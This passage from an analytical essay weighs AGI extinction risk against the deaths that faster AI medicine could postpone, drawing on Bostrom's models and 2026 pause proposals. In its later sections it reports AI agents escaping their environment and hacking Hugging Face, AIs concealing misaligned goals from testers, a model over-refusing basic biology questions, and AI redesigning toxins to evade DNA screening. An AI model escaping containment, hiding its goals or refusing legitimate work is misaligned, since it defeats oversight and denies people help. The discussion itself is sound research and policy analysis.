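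Bostrom's models allow for different preferences, through discounting and risk aversion, but they average over everybody. A person who doesn't want to take the gamble has to take it anyway. That makes a launch different from an experimental drug, which patients can refuse without stopping others from taking it.

Barnett answers that a pause also forces a choice on people. If a government stops companies from developing AI that would have produced a cure, he sees the patients who die as victims of the policy, just as they would be victims of a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating. His critics reply that failing to speed up a cure differs from causing the disease, and that we don't usually blame a scientist who retires a year before making a discovery. Barnett is right that patients waiting for treatment have not agreed to the delay. But an operation that could kill everyone in the city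 would need more than the patient's consent, and stopping that surgeon would not be an ordinary act of violence against the patient.

### The meaning of doom

In Bostrom's models, doom means that AI kills everyone, but he adds in a footnote that it can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, which shows how much it leaves out. It treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find that bargain monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the gamble is worse still, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

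Bostrom has replied that the 97% is only the risk below which a launch increases life expectancy, not the risk that is acceptable. The rule ignores fairness and risk aversion, among other things. He also sees a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same, and notes that a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These replies mean that an advocate of haste cannot rest the case on life expectancy alone.

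The definition could make AGI look either safer or more dangerous than it does from the headline probabilities. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of building one is higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, and on his assumptions could plausibly be as high as 100%. But a misaligned AI, or a few people in control of an obedient one, might keep humanity alive in conditions worse than death. His models leave out this possibility and count a failed launch only as the loss of all future years. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 49%.

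## How the answer differs by age, illness and income

Bostrom's timing rule gives one answer for the whole world because it uses the same death rate for everyone. Applying it to one person at a time shows how much people's interests conflict, since most 80-year-olds would die during the decades that a 20-year-old can wait for AGI to become safer.

### Age

An American's chance of dying within a year is about 0.08% at 20, 0.4% at 50, 1.5% at 65 and 5% at 80. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch immediately lowers everyone's death rate to 0.07%, and that safety research cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year. On these assumptions, each person should want to launch once the risk has fallen to a threshold that depends on their current death rate. At 65, the threshold is (0.015 − 0.0007)/(0.015 + 0.105), or about 12%, where 0.105 is the 10% annual fall expressed as a continuous rate.

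| Age | Yearly death rate | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.1% | Over 20 years |
| 50 | 0.4% | 3% | 9.5 years |
| 65 | 1.5% | 12% | 3 years |
| 80 | 5% | 32% | None |

The waits account for each person's death rate rising with age. A 20-year-old's death rate is already close to the rate AGI would bring, so an immediate launch would gain them almost nothing and could kill them. In *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers Who Attain Age 20*, Maleh, Yaw and Bosley (2026) estimate that an insured worker of that age has only a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age. Even the 80-year-old should wait almost three years if the risk starts at 50%.

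Men have more reason to hurry than women. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which uses federal figures for 2021, implies a death rate at 65 of about 2.0% for men and 1.2% for women, so their thresholds are about 15% and 10%. Both thresholds would be a little lower now, because death rates have fallen since 2021, a pandemic year. A newborn boy's life expectancy rose from 73.5 years at 2021 death rates to 75.8 at the 2023 rates in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*.

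The thresholds are based on treatment arriving the day AGI launches. In the middle scenario for AGI-era medicine, the first approvals come after eight years and wide use after 18. The next table shows each person's chance of surviving a lag of 10 or 18 years, and how many percentage points that chance falls if AGI comes a year later.

| Age now | Alive in 10 years | Lost to a year's delay | Alive in 18 years | Lost to a year's delay |
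|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.1 | 98% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.9 | 84% | 1.7 |
| 65 | 79% | 2.9 | 52% | 3.7 |
| 80 | 45% | 5.3 | 11% | 2.5 |

If AGI arrived today and the treatment followed ten years later, more than half of 80-year-olds would die before it came. With an 18-year lag, almost nine in ten would. So the people with the most reason to hurry are the least likely to live long enough to be treated. Getting AGI a year sooner would still help 80-year-olds most if the lag were ten years, but with an 18-year lag it would help 65-year-olds more than 80-year-olds. With the slow scenario's 35-year lag, people who are now about 50 would gain most.

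The lag does not make the timing rule more cautious. For an 80-year-old, a ten-year lag raises the threshold from 32% to about 52%. When the treatment arrives, that person will be 90 and have a yearly death rate of about 12%, so each further year of waiting is very dangerous. On this arithmetic, a 45% chance of living another 1,400 years is still worth far more than the few years the person would otherwise have.

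That result depends entirely on rejuvenation. If AGI only halved death rates, a 77-year-old would have the risks of a 69-year-old and could expect to live about 15.5 more years instead of 10.3. A ten-year lag would reduce that gain of about five years to about two, because only about half of today's 77-year-olds would still be alive to benefit, and they would be 87.

### Illness

If a disease kills half of its patients within two years, the timing rule gives a patient a threshold of about 77%, but that patient has only a 25% chance of living four years, 6% of living eight and 3% of living ten. If treatment is four years away, a year's delay lowers the patient's chance of receiving it by seven percentage points. If it is ten years away, the same delay lowers that chance by less than one point, because the patient will almost certainly have died either way.

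Patients like this may not have to wait for approval, since they can join trials. If AGI produced a candidate treatment ready for testing after two years, half of them would still be alive. Most would not get a place in the trial, though, and the first candidate often fails. The case for speed is strongest for people with a fatal disease whose cause doctors already understand, because a treatment could reach them quickly. Without AGI, KJ Muldoon's doctors made his gene editor in only six months.

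People with chronic, nonfatal illnesses, such as severe depression or back pain, are more likely to live to see a cure and may also accept more risk. At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is about 2% for a 50-year-old whose life would be no better after AGI and 13% for one whose life would be twice as good.

Without discounting, the second figure is only 3.3%. Someone in pain would also have centuries of good life to lose if AGI came too soon, so a person who values future years as much as present ones should still wait for better odds. Illness is therefore a reason to hurry mainly for people who badly want relief soon, as many ill people do.

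### Income and priority for the worse off

Many people think policy should give extra weight to gains for those who are worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching AGI earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from taking the risk, and the old and the sick are less able to wait for the risk to fall.

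He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who could wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller for the average number of years people have left, but people in rich countries still have more.

However, giving extra weight to the worse off increases the weight of their losses as well as their gains. Suppose the world consists of two equally sized groups, one comfortable and one poor, and extinction would take the same number of years of life from each. To get AGI a year sooner, the comfortable group could accept 0.10 percentage points of added extinction risk and the poor group only 0.04, because fewer poor people would receive the new treatments. The break-even risk for the whole population is 0.07 points if both groups count equally, and 0.055 if the poor count three times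 as much. Priority for the worse off therefore favours speed only if they would accept more risk for their own benefit than other people would for theirs.

The medical case for rushing to AGI is doubtful for the poor, because so many of them die of conditions that doctors can already treat. A better drug does little for a child whose parents can't reach a clinic that has antibiotics.

New treatments also tend to reach poor countries later. A 65-year-old in a rich country has about an 84% chance of surviving an eight-year lag. Someone the same age in a poor country, with twice the death rate and an 18-year lag, has a 27% chance but faces the same risk of extinction.

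Bostrom's best reply is that AGI could bring the poor much more than medicine. If it made them rich, they could pay for clinics as well as drugs, and would gain more than people who are already comfortable. But this depends on AGI's owners or governments sharing the wealth. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AGI development might benefit more than others, but he treats the question as outside the scope of his paper.

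Giving priority to the poor is a much clearer reason to deliver existing treatments, which involves no risk of extinction, than to rush to AGI. Governments could do both, so this priority does not settle how fast to develop AGI. But it does mean that poverty adds little to the medical case for haste unless AGI's medical benefits reach poor people.

### Whose years count more

Age makes it harder to say who is worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life, and a 20-year-old is in the opposite position. Bostrom compares several ways of deciding which of them has the stronger claim.

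| What makes a person worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years remaining | The old and the dying | Earlier |
| Few years already lived | The young | Later |
| A short life in total | People who will die early | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Dying before about 70, with little value in later years | People who have not reached 70 | Later |

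Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease and will both die at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say the 10-year-old has a stronger claim merely for having lived less so far. Without the drug, the two would have equally short lives, so the third view treats them alike, which he finds more plausible.

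His claim that the third view favours an earlier launch in rich countries is weaker. He extrapolates recent gains in life expectancy and suggests that people now around 80 may have the shortest total lives, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. But at the death rates in the Florida table, a newborn boy can expect to live to 73.5, a man of 65 to 82 and a man of 77 to 86.5. The older men's figures are higher because they have already survived the dangers that kill some people young. Medical progress during the boy's lifetime would have to add about 13 years to his life expectancy to match the 77-year-old's. That is possible, but gains in life expectancy have been slowing.

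The fourth view resembles what medical ethicists call "fair innings", an idea Bostrom attributes to John Harris (1985) and Alan Williams (1997). On this view, someone who dies before reaching a normal lifespan has missed a fair share of life, so health services should give that person priority over someone who has already reached it. A fair share depends on what other people get, so if it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to match.

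Bostrom distinguishes this from what he calls the "full cup", the idea that extra years are worth little after about age 70. If that were true, AGI's success would be worth less, since most of the 1,400 years would add little value. The young would also have more to lose from a failed launch than the old, who would already have lived nearly all their valuable years.

He replies that people confuse old age with the things that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. If AGI restored youthful health, he sees no reason why life should lose its value at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live, and patients still alive a year later were even less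 willing to trade time for health.

This is good evidence against the full cup, at least for people in their eighties. It is much weaker evidence against fair innings, which is a view about fairness. Even if an 80-year-old values another year as highly as anyone does, it may be unfair to expose a 20-year-old to a large risk of death to provide it.

### People who would wait and people who would not

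Emma Pierson has more to gain from a cancer cure than most people, but she hopes AI development will slow down. Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, explains why in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). At 20 she learned that she carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. At 35 she had her ovaries removed, which caused immediate menopause. Carriers of her mutation have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by 40, and her mother developed it at 45.

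One of her reasons is that she doubts AI will cure cancer soon enough to bet her life on it, because researchers can't experiment freely on patients and haven't yet made full use of the AI they have. She also thinks society isn't ready for the wider effects of stronger models. Her example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company at first blocked from answering most basic biology questions for fear that someone would use it to make weapons. That left it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, but in a passage that Transformer quotes, she writes that she "will wait a little longer" for one.

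Her choice to wait could also be in her own interest. Suppose the mutation raised her yearly death rate to 0.6%, several times the usual rate for an American woman of 35. The timing rule would then give her a threshold of about 5%, or 11% if treatment took ten years to arrive. If she thinks the danger is above that threshold, she should want to wait even if she cares only about how long she lives. Unlike a patient with advanced cancer, she can also have scans and preventive surgery while she waits.

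The investor Marc Andreessen is among those who oppose waiting. He wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. A patient like Amodei's father, who just missed a cure, would die during Pierson's "little longer".

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) cites a study which found that about 70% of terminally ill people have a strong will to live. This shows why advice to be patient may sound callous to the dying when it comes from healthy people. It doesn't show that the dying want faster AI, since some may put their grandchildren's safety first.

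### Brain preservation

Some people hope that the dying could wait after death for future medicine to revive them, and preservation organisations try to protect their brains from decay until then. One method replaces much of the water in the tissue with chemicals that limit ice damage, then cools the tissue to a very low temperature. Another uses aldehydes, such as formaldehyde, to lock proteins in place, and some laboratories combine the two. Several hundred people worldwide have undergone preservation, according to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, but nobody has yet revived any of them.

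The idea assumes that the brain stores long-term memories and personality in its physical structure, so they can survive when its activity stops. Some evidence for this comes from heart operations in which surgeons cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops. *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality.

In another experiment, scientists froze and revived worms, which still showed behaviour they had learned beforehand. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* warns that nobody has independently repeated that result, and that the worm has about 300 neurons while a human brain has 86 billion.

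Experts disagree about whether a preserved brain would keep its memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it is that scientists could in theory recover at least some long-term memories from a brain preserved under ideal conditions. The median estimate was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median. The median forecast for a working computer emulation of a human brain, one possible route to revival, was about 2125.

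The median estimate in the later survey of 334 American doctors was 25.5%, and 47% of the doctors found revival implausible. Both surveys asked about ideal cases. The doctors had to imagine a patient who was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose scans and biopsies showed an intact brain. Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes preservation. Only about 7% of the larger group of neuroscientists replied to the first survey, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to take part.

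Real cases can be much worse. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in her early fifties with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, who chose assisted suicide and asked for her brain to be preserved. She had planned ahead and a university hospital was ready to help, but doctors could not remove her brain until 20 hours after she died. A sample still showed connections between neurons, but also extensive damage to the surrounding tissue. Official and practical delays kept the brains of two similar patients from reaching the hospital for more than 24 hours, and both brains had visibly begun to break down.

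Starting preservation before the heart stops would probably give better results, but apparently no country allows it. In the survey of doctors, 44% thought it should be legal for patients who have chosen assisted dying, and 29% disagreed. Legalising it would create a danger that people would end their lives early to improve their chance of a revival that may never come.

A rough calculation shows how far preservation is from solving the problem. It uses the doctors' 25% as the chance that an ideally preserved brain keeps what matters. If one preservation in five comes close to the ideal, storage has a 50% chance of lasting long enough, and there is then a 50% chance that someone can and will revive the person, the overall chance is 1.25%. The one-in-five and 50% figures are guesses, and revival would also require humanity to survive AGI.

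If preservation gave every dying person a 25% chance of revival, the 80-year-old's threshold would fall from 32% to 26%, because dying before AGI would no longer rule out living after it. A chance of about 1% would barely change the threshold.

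## Choosing a pace of development

Whether a slowdown is worth its medical cost depends on how long it delays AGI, how far it lowers the risk of catastrophe, how much of the delay passes through to medicine, and what people do for health in the meantime. On the illustrative figures, a year's delay means 24 million fewer postponed deaths, so a slowdown pays for itself if

fall in extinction risk > 0.3 percentage points × years of delay × pass-through.

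If we count years of life instead of deaths, the 0.3 becomes 0.07. Suppose a policy delays AGI by a year and its medical benefits by nine months, and the risk of extinction without the policy is 10%. If we count deaths, the policy has to bring that risk below about 9.8% to be worth the delay. Better health care in the meantime reduces the loss from the delay, but only if it postpones deaths that AGI would otherwise have postponed.

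### Three proposals from 2026

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. To limit how fast AI can improve itself, the law would also make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build later ones.

The rule would delay AI by longer than a single wait because it applies to each new model in turn. The delay would not be many times longer, though, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould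 and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence.

A pause can also cause a delay much shorter than the pause itself. Anthropic is postponing one large training run by six weeks while its other research continues, and Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The table assumes full pass-through.

| Policy | Delay to AGI | Fewer postponed deaths | Fall in risk needed, counting deaths | Fall in risk needed, counting years of life |
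|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 4 weeks | 2 million | 0.02 points | 0.006 points |
| Any policy that delays AGI by 90 days | 90 days | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.02 points |
| 90-day wait for each new model | 5 months | 10 million | 0.12 points | 0.03 points |
| One-year slowdown | 1 year | 24 million | 0.3 points | 0.07 points |
| Ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 240 million | 3 points | 0.7 points |

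The more careful estimate of 10 to 19 million postponed deaths a year would lower these figures by a fifth to three-fifths. The last row is the roughest, because the delay formula works well only for fairly short delays.

By this measure, Amodei's waiting period would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If the risk is 10%, a five-month delay would have to remove about one-eightieth of it. The rule would also let biologists use a new model as soon as the company released it, so patients would lose only what later models would have added.

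But nobody has measured how much waiting would improve safety. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day version. Olle Häggström, who had criticised Bostrom's paper, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changes Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver should stop.

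*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its 1,171 signatories include Amodei. The letter sets no delay, and patients lose nothing unless somebody uses the tools. If there were a one-in-five chance that governments would use them to delay AGI by a year, the expected loss would be about 5 million postponed deaths, and the tools would have to lower the risk by 0.06 percentage points on average to make up for it. That seems easy to achieve if governments use them mainly when the danger looks high.

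Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, says that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Even that would delay some medical progress, because AI would otherwise have advanced faster still.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown of many years with China. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

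Whether taking a decade is justified depends mostly on how dangerous AGI is to begin with. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed his estimates in a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the ten-year plan. A fall from 50% to 15% is more than ten times the three percentage points required. But someone who puts the initial risk at 2% could not justify the decade on the existing-people view, because even eliminating the risk would reduce it by only two points.

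For risks in between, whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how fast safety improves. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, it reaches 3.5% after ten years. Even the tenth year removes 0.39 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.3 lost by waiting that year. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, every year of waiting loses more than it gains.

The decade of delay might also mean losing less than ten years of AGI-era medicine. In the scenario, AI matches top human experts by the mid-2030s and stays at that level while safety research continues, so AGI would arrive perhaps five years late rather than ten. If AGI could deliver most of the cures without superintelligence, the delay would mean failing to postpone about 120 million deaths, and the required fall in risk would be 1.5 percentage points.

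### Before AGI or after it

A year's delay harms patients about equally whether it comes before AGI exists or between its creation and its wide release, but it may improve safety by very different amounts. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress just after AGI is created. The next table applies the rates of progress from one of his scenarios to a starting risk of 20%.

| When the slowdown happens | Length | Fall in risk | Fewer postponed deaths |
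|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 1 year | 20% to 19% | 24 million |
| Just after AGI exists | 3–4 months | 20% to 14% | 7 million |
| The following year | 1 year | 14% to 10.5% | 24 million |
| The year after that | 1 year | 10.5% to 9.9% | 24 million |

For each death that AGI would have postponed, a delay in the months just after AGI is created reduces risk about 20 times as much as a year's delay beforehand. This supports Bostrom's advice to develop AGI quickly and then slow down. How long the pause should last depends on how many deaths AGI would prevent. If it would prevent nearly all deaths, each year of pause has to reduce risk by about 0.7 percentage points, so the pause should end at 1.3 years, after the progress in the second row of the table. If it would prevent the illustrative 24 million deaths a year, the threshold is 0.3 points, and another five years would be worthwhile.

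The advice is weakest in assuming that developers could stop. Commercial and military pressure to continue would be strongest just when AGI became possible. By then, AI might also be improving itself so quickly that the time for a useful pause would pass before anyone agreed to one. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence by about early 2028 if nobody intervenes. He argues that avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, unless the leading company makes its AI safe during the rapid advance. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, also wants a pause until safety and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

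AGI could also do harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A much more capable system could do far more damage from inside a laboratory. Kokotajlo adds that testing the real system may not reveal its worst faults, because an AI with the wrong goals could hide those goals until it was too late to act. He thinks that developers will probably have to stop and reassess several times and that this will take more than a year.

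Safety research before AGI may also be more productive than Bostrom assumes. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are close enough to dangerous ones that researchers can learn a great deal from them.

A waiting period imposes a short pause after each new model, so nobody has to choose a single moment to pause. In annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, then may use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. Training can continue during the wait, because blocking it would discourage developers from submitting models for early tests and would let ideas for better models pile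 up until the wait ended. This version is stricter than Amodei's, since a company's own biologists would also have to wait to use the model.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some have good replies.

| What could go wrong | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, and people refuse another when they need it | Tie it to measured abilities instead of a date |
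| Bad rules add paperwork without reducing danger | Put independent evaluators inside companies |
| Work moves underground or to less careful developers | Watch the large data centres that such work needs |
| A military exemption moves AI into secret programmes | Allow no exemption, though governments may insist on one |
| Nothing terrible happens, and people stop believing warnings | Give probabilities instead of predicting disaster |
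| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value | Governments already know about it |
| Countries cheat on a treaty or accuse each other of cheating | Agree on inspections beforehand |
| A recession makes people pessimistic and hostile | Let businesses keep using existing AI |
| The world stays exposed longer to other dangers that AGI could reduce | Use present models for defence, which helps only partly |
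| Enforcement creates an oppressive state | Monitor data centres rather than individuals |
| Chips and algorithms improve, and AI leaps ahead afterwards | Limit computing power too, and restart gradually |
| Some campaigners turn violent | Condemn violence, which is no part of a lawful pause |
| AI companies unite against safety researchers | Many company leaders now support pacing |
| A temporary pause becomes permanent | Set an expiry date and a test for restarting |

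The last danger could easily do more harm than the planned delay. Suppose a one-year pause has a 2% chance of lasting another 50 years, and other research does not achieve the same medical gains in that time. That adds one expected year of delay, or 24 million deaths that AGI would have postponed, which doubles the expected harm from the pause. An expiry date reduces this risk, but a later government could extend the pause.

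In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause might never really end, because rapid progress depends on huge investment, which depends on investors' confidence. If a pause frightened investors away, only the slow improvement of computer chips would keep AI advancing. This is a serious possibility, but it conflicts with the fear that AI would leap ahead after a pause, because a collapse in investment would leave developers with fewer new chips. Opponents of a pause can cite either danger, but should not combine them as if both were likely at once.

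The case for a pause also depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new bureaucracy and ends when a competitor catches up, but leads are only a few months long. A national moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers in the table. A worldwide ban could prevent work from moving to another country, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, since no country could continue development. He also describes an intermediate option in which the United States and China agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

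### Rivals who will not slow down

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. AI companies face the same problem with each other. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), many of their leaders think the pace may soon have to slow, but none can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic has said that any pause would need all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the company's call was genuine.

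The argument about rivals adds little to the medical case for haste. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps going while the United States pauses for two years. AGI then arrives at most six months late. If Chinese companies share the resulting medicine, the delay means at most about 12 million deaths that earlier AGI would have postponed, instead of the 48 million from a full two-year delay. The pause also allows at most six months of extra safety work, and it could raise the danger if the Chinese developers were less careful. A determined rival is therefore a strong reason not to pause alone for long, but more because of power and safety than because of cures.

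Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a country can take short steps alone without losing its whole lead. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

A longer slowdown would need verification. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. To discourage cheating, Kokotajlo also proposes that governments destroy data centres built during the deal if it collapses. The political obstacles are greater than the technical ones. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic",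 though the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents. By the project's own estimate, something like its plan has a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### Separating medicine from the race

Governments could speed up medicine while slowing the most general AI. A comment on *The costs of caution*, an essay about slowing AI, argues that caution about large language models need not delay medicine if medical AI does not resemble them. This argument was more convincing when the two kinds of AI were more distinct. Drug designers now combine specialised programs with general models that plan research, so the two can only be partly separated. Even so, several policies would help patients without a race to AGI.

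| Policy | Example of cost | When patients gain | Its own dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver known treatments | About $10 billion a year to reverse the 2025 fall in health aid | Within months or a few years | Waste, and drug resistance if treatment is careless |
| Reform trials | Mostly staff and new rules | After a few years | Harmful or useless drugs reach the market |
| Use current models in clinics and research | Four cents per patient in the Kenyan trial | At once in clinics, 2030s for new drugs | Wrong advice, and misuse of biological knowledge |
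| Build specialised biological AI | The $5 billion that Isomorphic raised | Mostly the 2030s | Design of toxins and pathogens |
| Study ageing | Roughly $50 million for a trial of metformin | A decade or more | Cancer and other effects of altering cells |

Delivering existing care is both the fastest and the safest option. Reversing the aid cuts might prevent more than 1.5 million deaths a year, while a five-month delay to AGI would mean a one-time loss of 10 million postponed deaths. Aid would take six or seven years to offset that loss in deaths. In years of life it could take less than 18 months, because many of the people aid saves are children and young adults. If each gained 50 years, aid would add 75 million years of life annually, compared with a total loss of about 100 million from the delay.

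Governments could restore aid while also rushing to AGI, so restoring aid is a way to compensate for delay rather than a reason for it. It makes sense to pair aid with a slowdown if the slowdown makes governments more willing to pay for aid, or if they want to make up for the harm caused by waiting.

Trial reform would bring treatments to patients sooner, but it would also make a delay to AGI more harmful. With shorter queues for trials, more of each year's delay to AGI would become a delay in treatment. This is not an argument against reform, since everybody would still be treated earlier than without it.

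Javorsky's plan for cancer, *The Roadmap Forward*, would let regulators conditionally approve drugs that show early signs of benefit, then require confirmatory trials and withdraw the drugs that fail. It acknowledges that weak enforcement of such requirements has already damaged public trust. Faster approval without quick withdrawal would leave more patients taking drugs that do not work.

The plan also warns against adding AI to a badly organised health system. Software that writes up doctors' notes was meant to save time, but it also led to "upcoding", in which hospitals bill for more expensive care. So using more AI in clinics would not automatically make treatment cheaper or better.

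Ageing research is the slowest of these policies but could change the argument about AGI the most, because so much of the case for hurrying depends on rejuvenation. Yet the organisers of TAME, a proposed trial of whether metformin delays the diseases of old age in about 3,000 people, spent about ten years looking for money. The trial might well fail, but its $50 million cost is very small for evidence about whether a drug can slow ageing.

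### Misuse of biological AI

A program that designs medicines can also design poisons. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues reported that they had set their drug-design software to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 such molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have required chemicals, equipment and skill. But the software was the kind of specialised tool that people recommend as a safer alternative to AGI.

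Pathogens are more worrying than poisons because they spread. One safeguard is for companies that make DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The software's makers updated it, but about 3% of the designs judged most likely to work still got through. Buyers can also order from companies that do not screen.

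Developers can leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the data for its genome model Evo 2. But the model is freely available, so someone with the right data and skills could train it further. Blocking biology questions has drawbacks too, as Pierson's example of Fable 5 shows. It seems better to give vetted researchers full access and everyone else a restricted version, although vetting can fail.

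The calculation used for AGI can also estimate how much added pandemic risk would outweigh the health benefits of specialised AI and today's models. By 2050, these systems might postpone about 2.2 million deaths a year. Counting only deaths, that would outweigh an increase of almost nine percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 25 million people. For a pathogen that could kill everyone, the limit is an increase of only 0.03 percentage points in that yearly chance. Most medical AI, such as software that reads mammograms, adds nothing to either risk, so restrictions can focus on models trained to design viruses or predict how they spread.

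AGI would pose these dangers too, since it could do anything the specialised models can and could guide an unskilled person through the laboratory work. Slowing general AI reduces that risk, but a government that then rushed to release every biological model would undo part of that reduction.

### Whether money and talent would move

Advocates of a slowdown sometimes assume that the money and people now devoted to AGI would move to medicine. The idea is tempting because the sums are large. Javorsky expects investors to spend $540 billion on superintelligence in 2026, and one per cent of that would be $5.4 billion, three-quarters of the National Cancer Institute's annual budget.

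A slowdown in AGI development should get credit only for medical spending that somebody has arranged, through taxes, public budgets or binding commitments from AI companies. Investors are backing AGI because they expect enormous profits, and limiting AGI would not make tuberculosis vaccines or new antibiotics profitable. Much of the money might go into other software or never be raised. Many engineers who train language models would need years to become useful biologists, and data centres cannot be turned into clinics.

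Computing power would be easier to redirect. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. Lifland also prefers limiting computing power for AI research over Amodei's plan, which would block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. Such a limit would slow the race directly and leave more chips for hospitals, universities and drug companies to rent. These renters would still have to outbid other customers, so a government that wanted the chips to benefit patients would have to reserve some for medical research or help pay for them.
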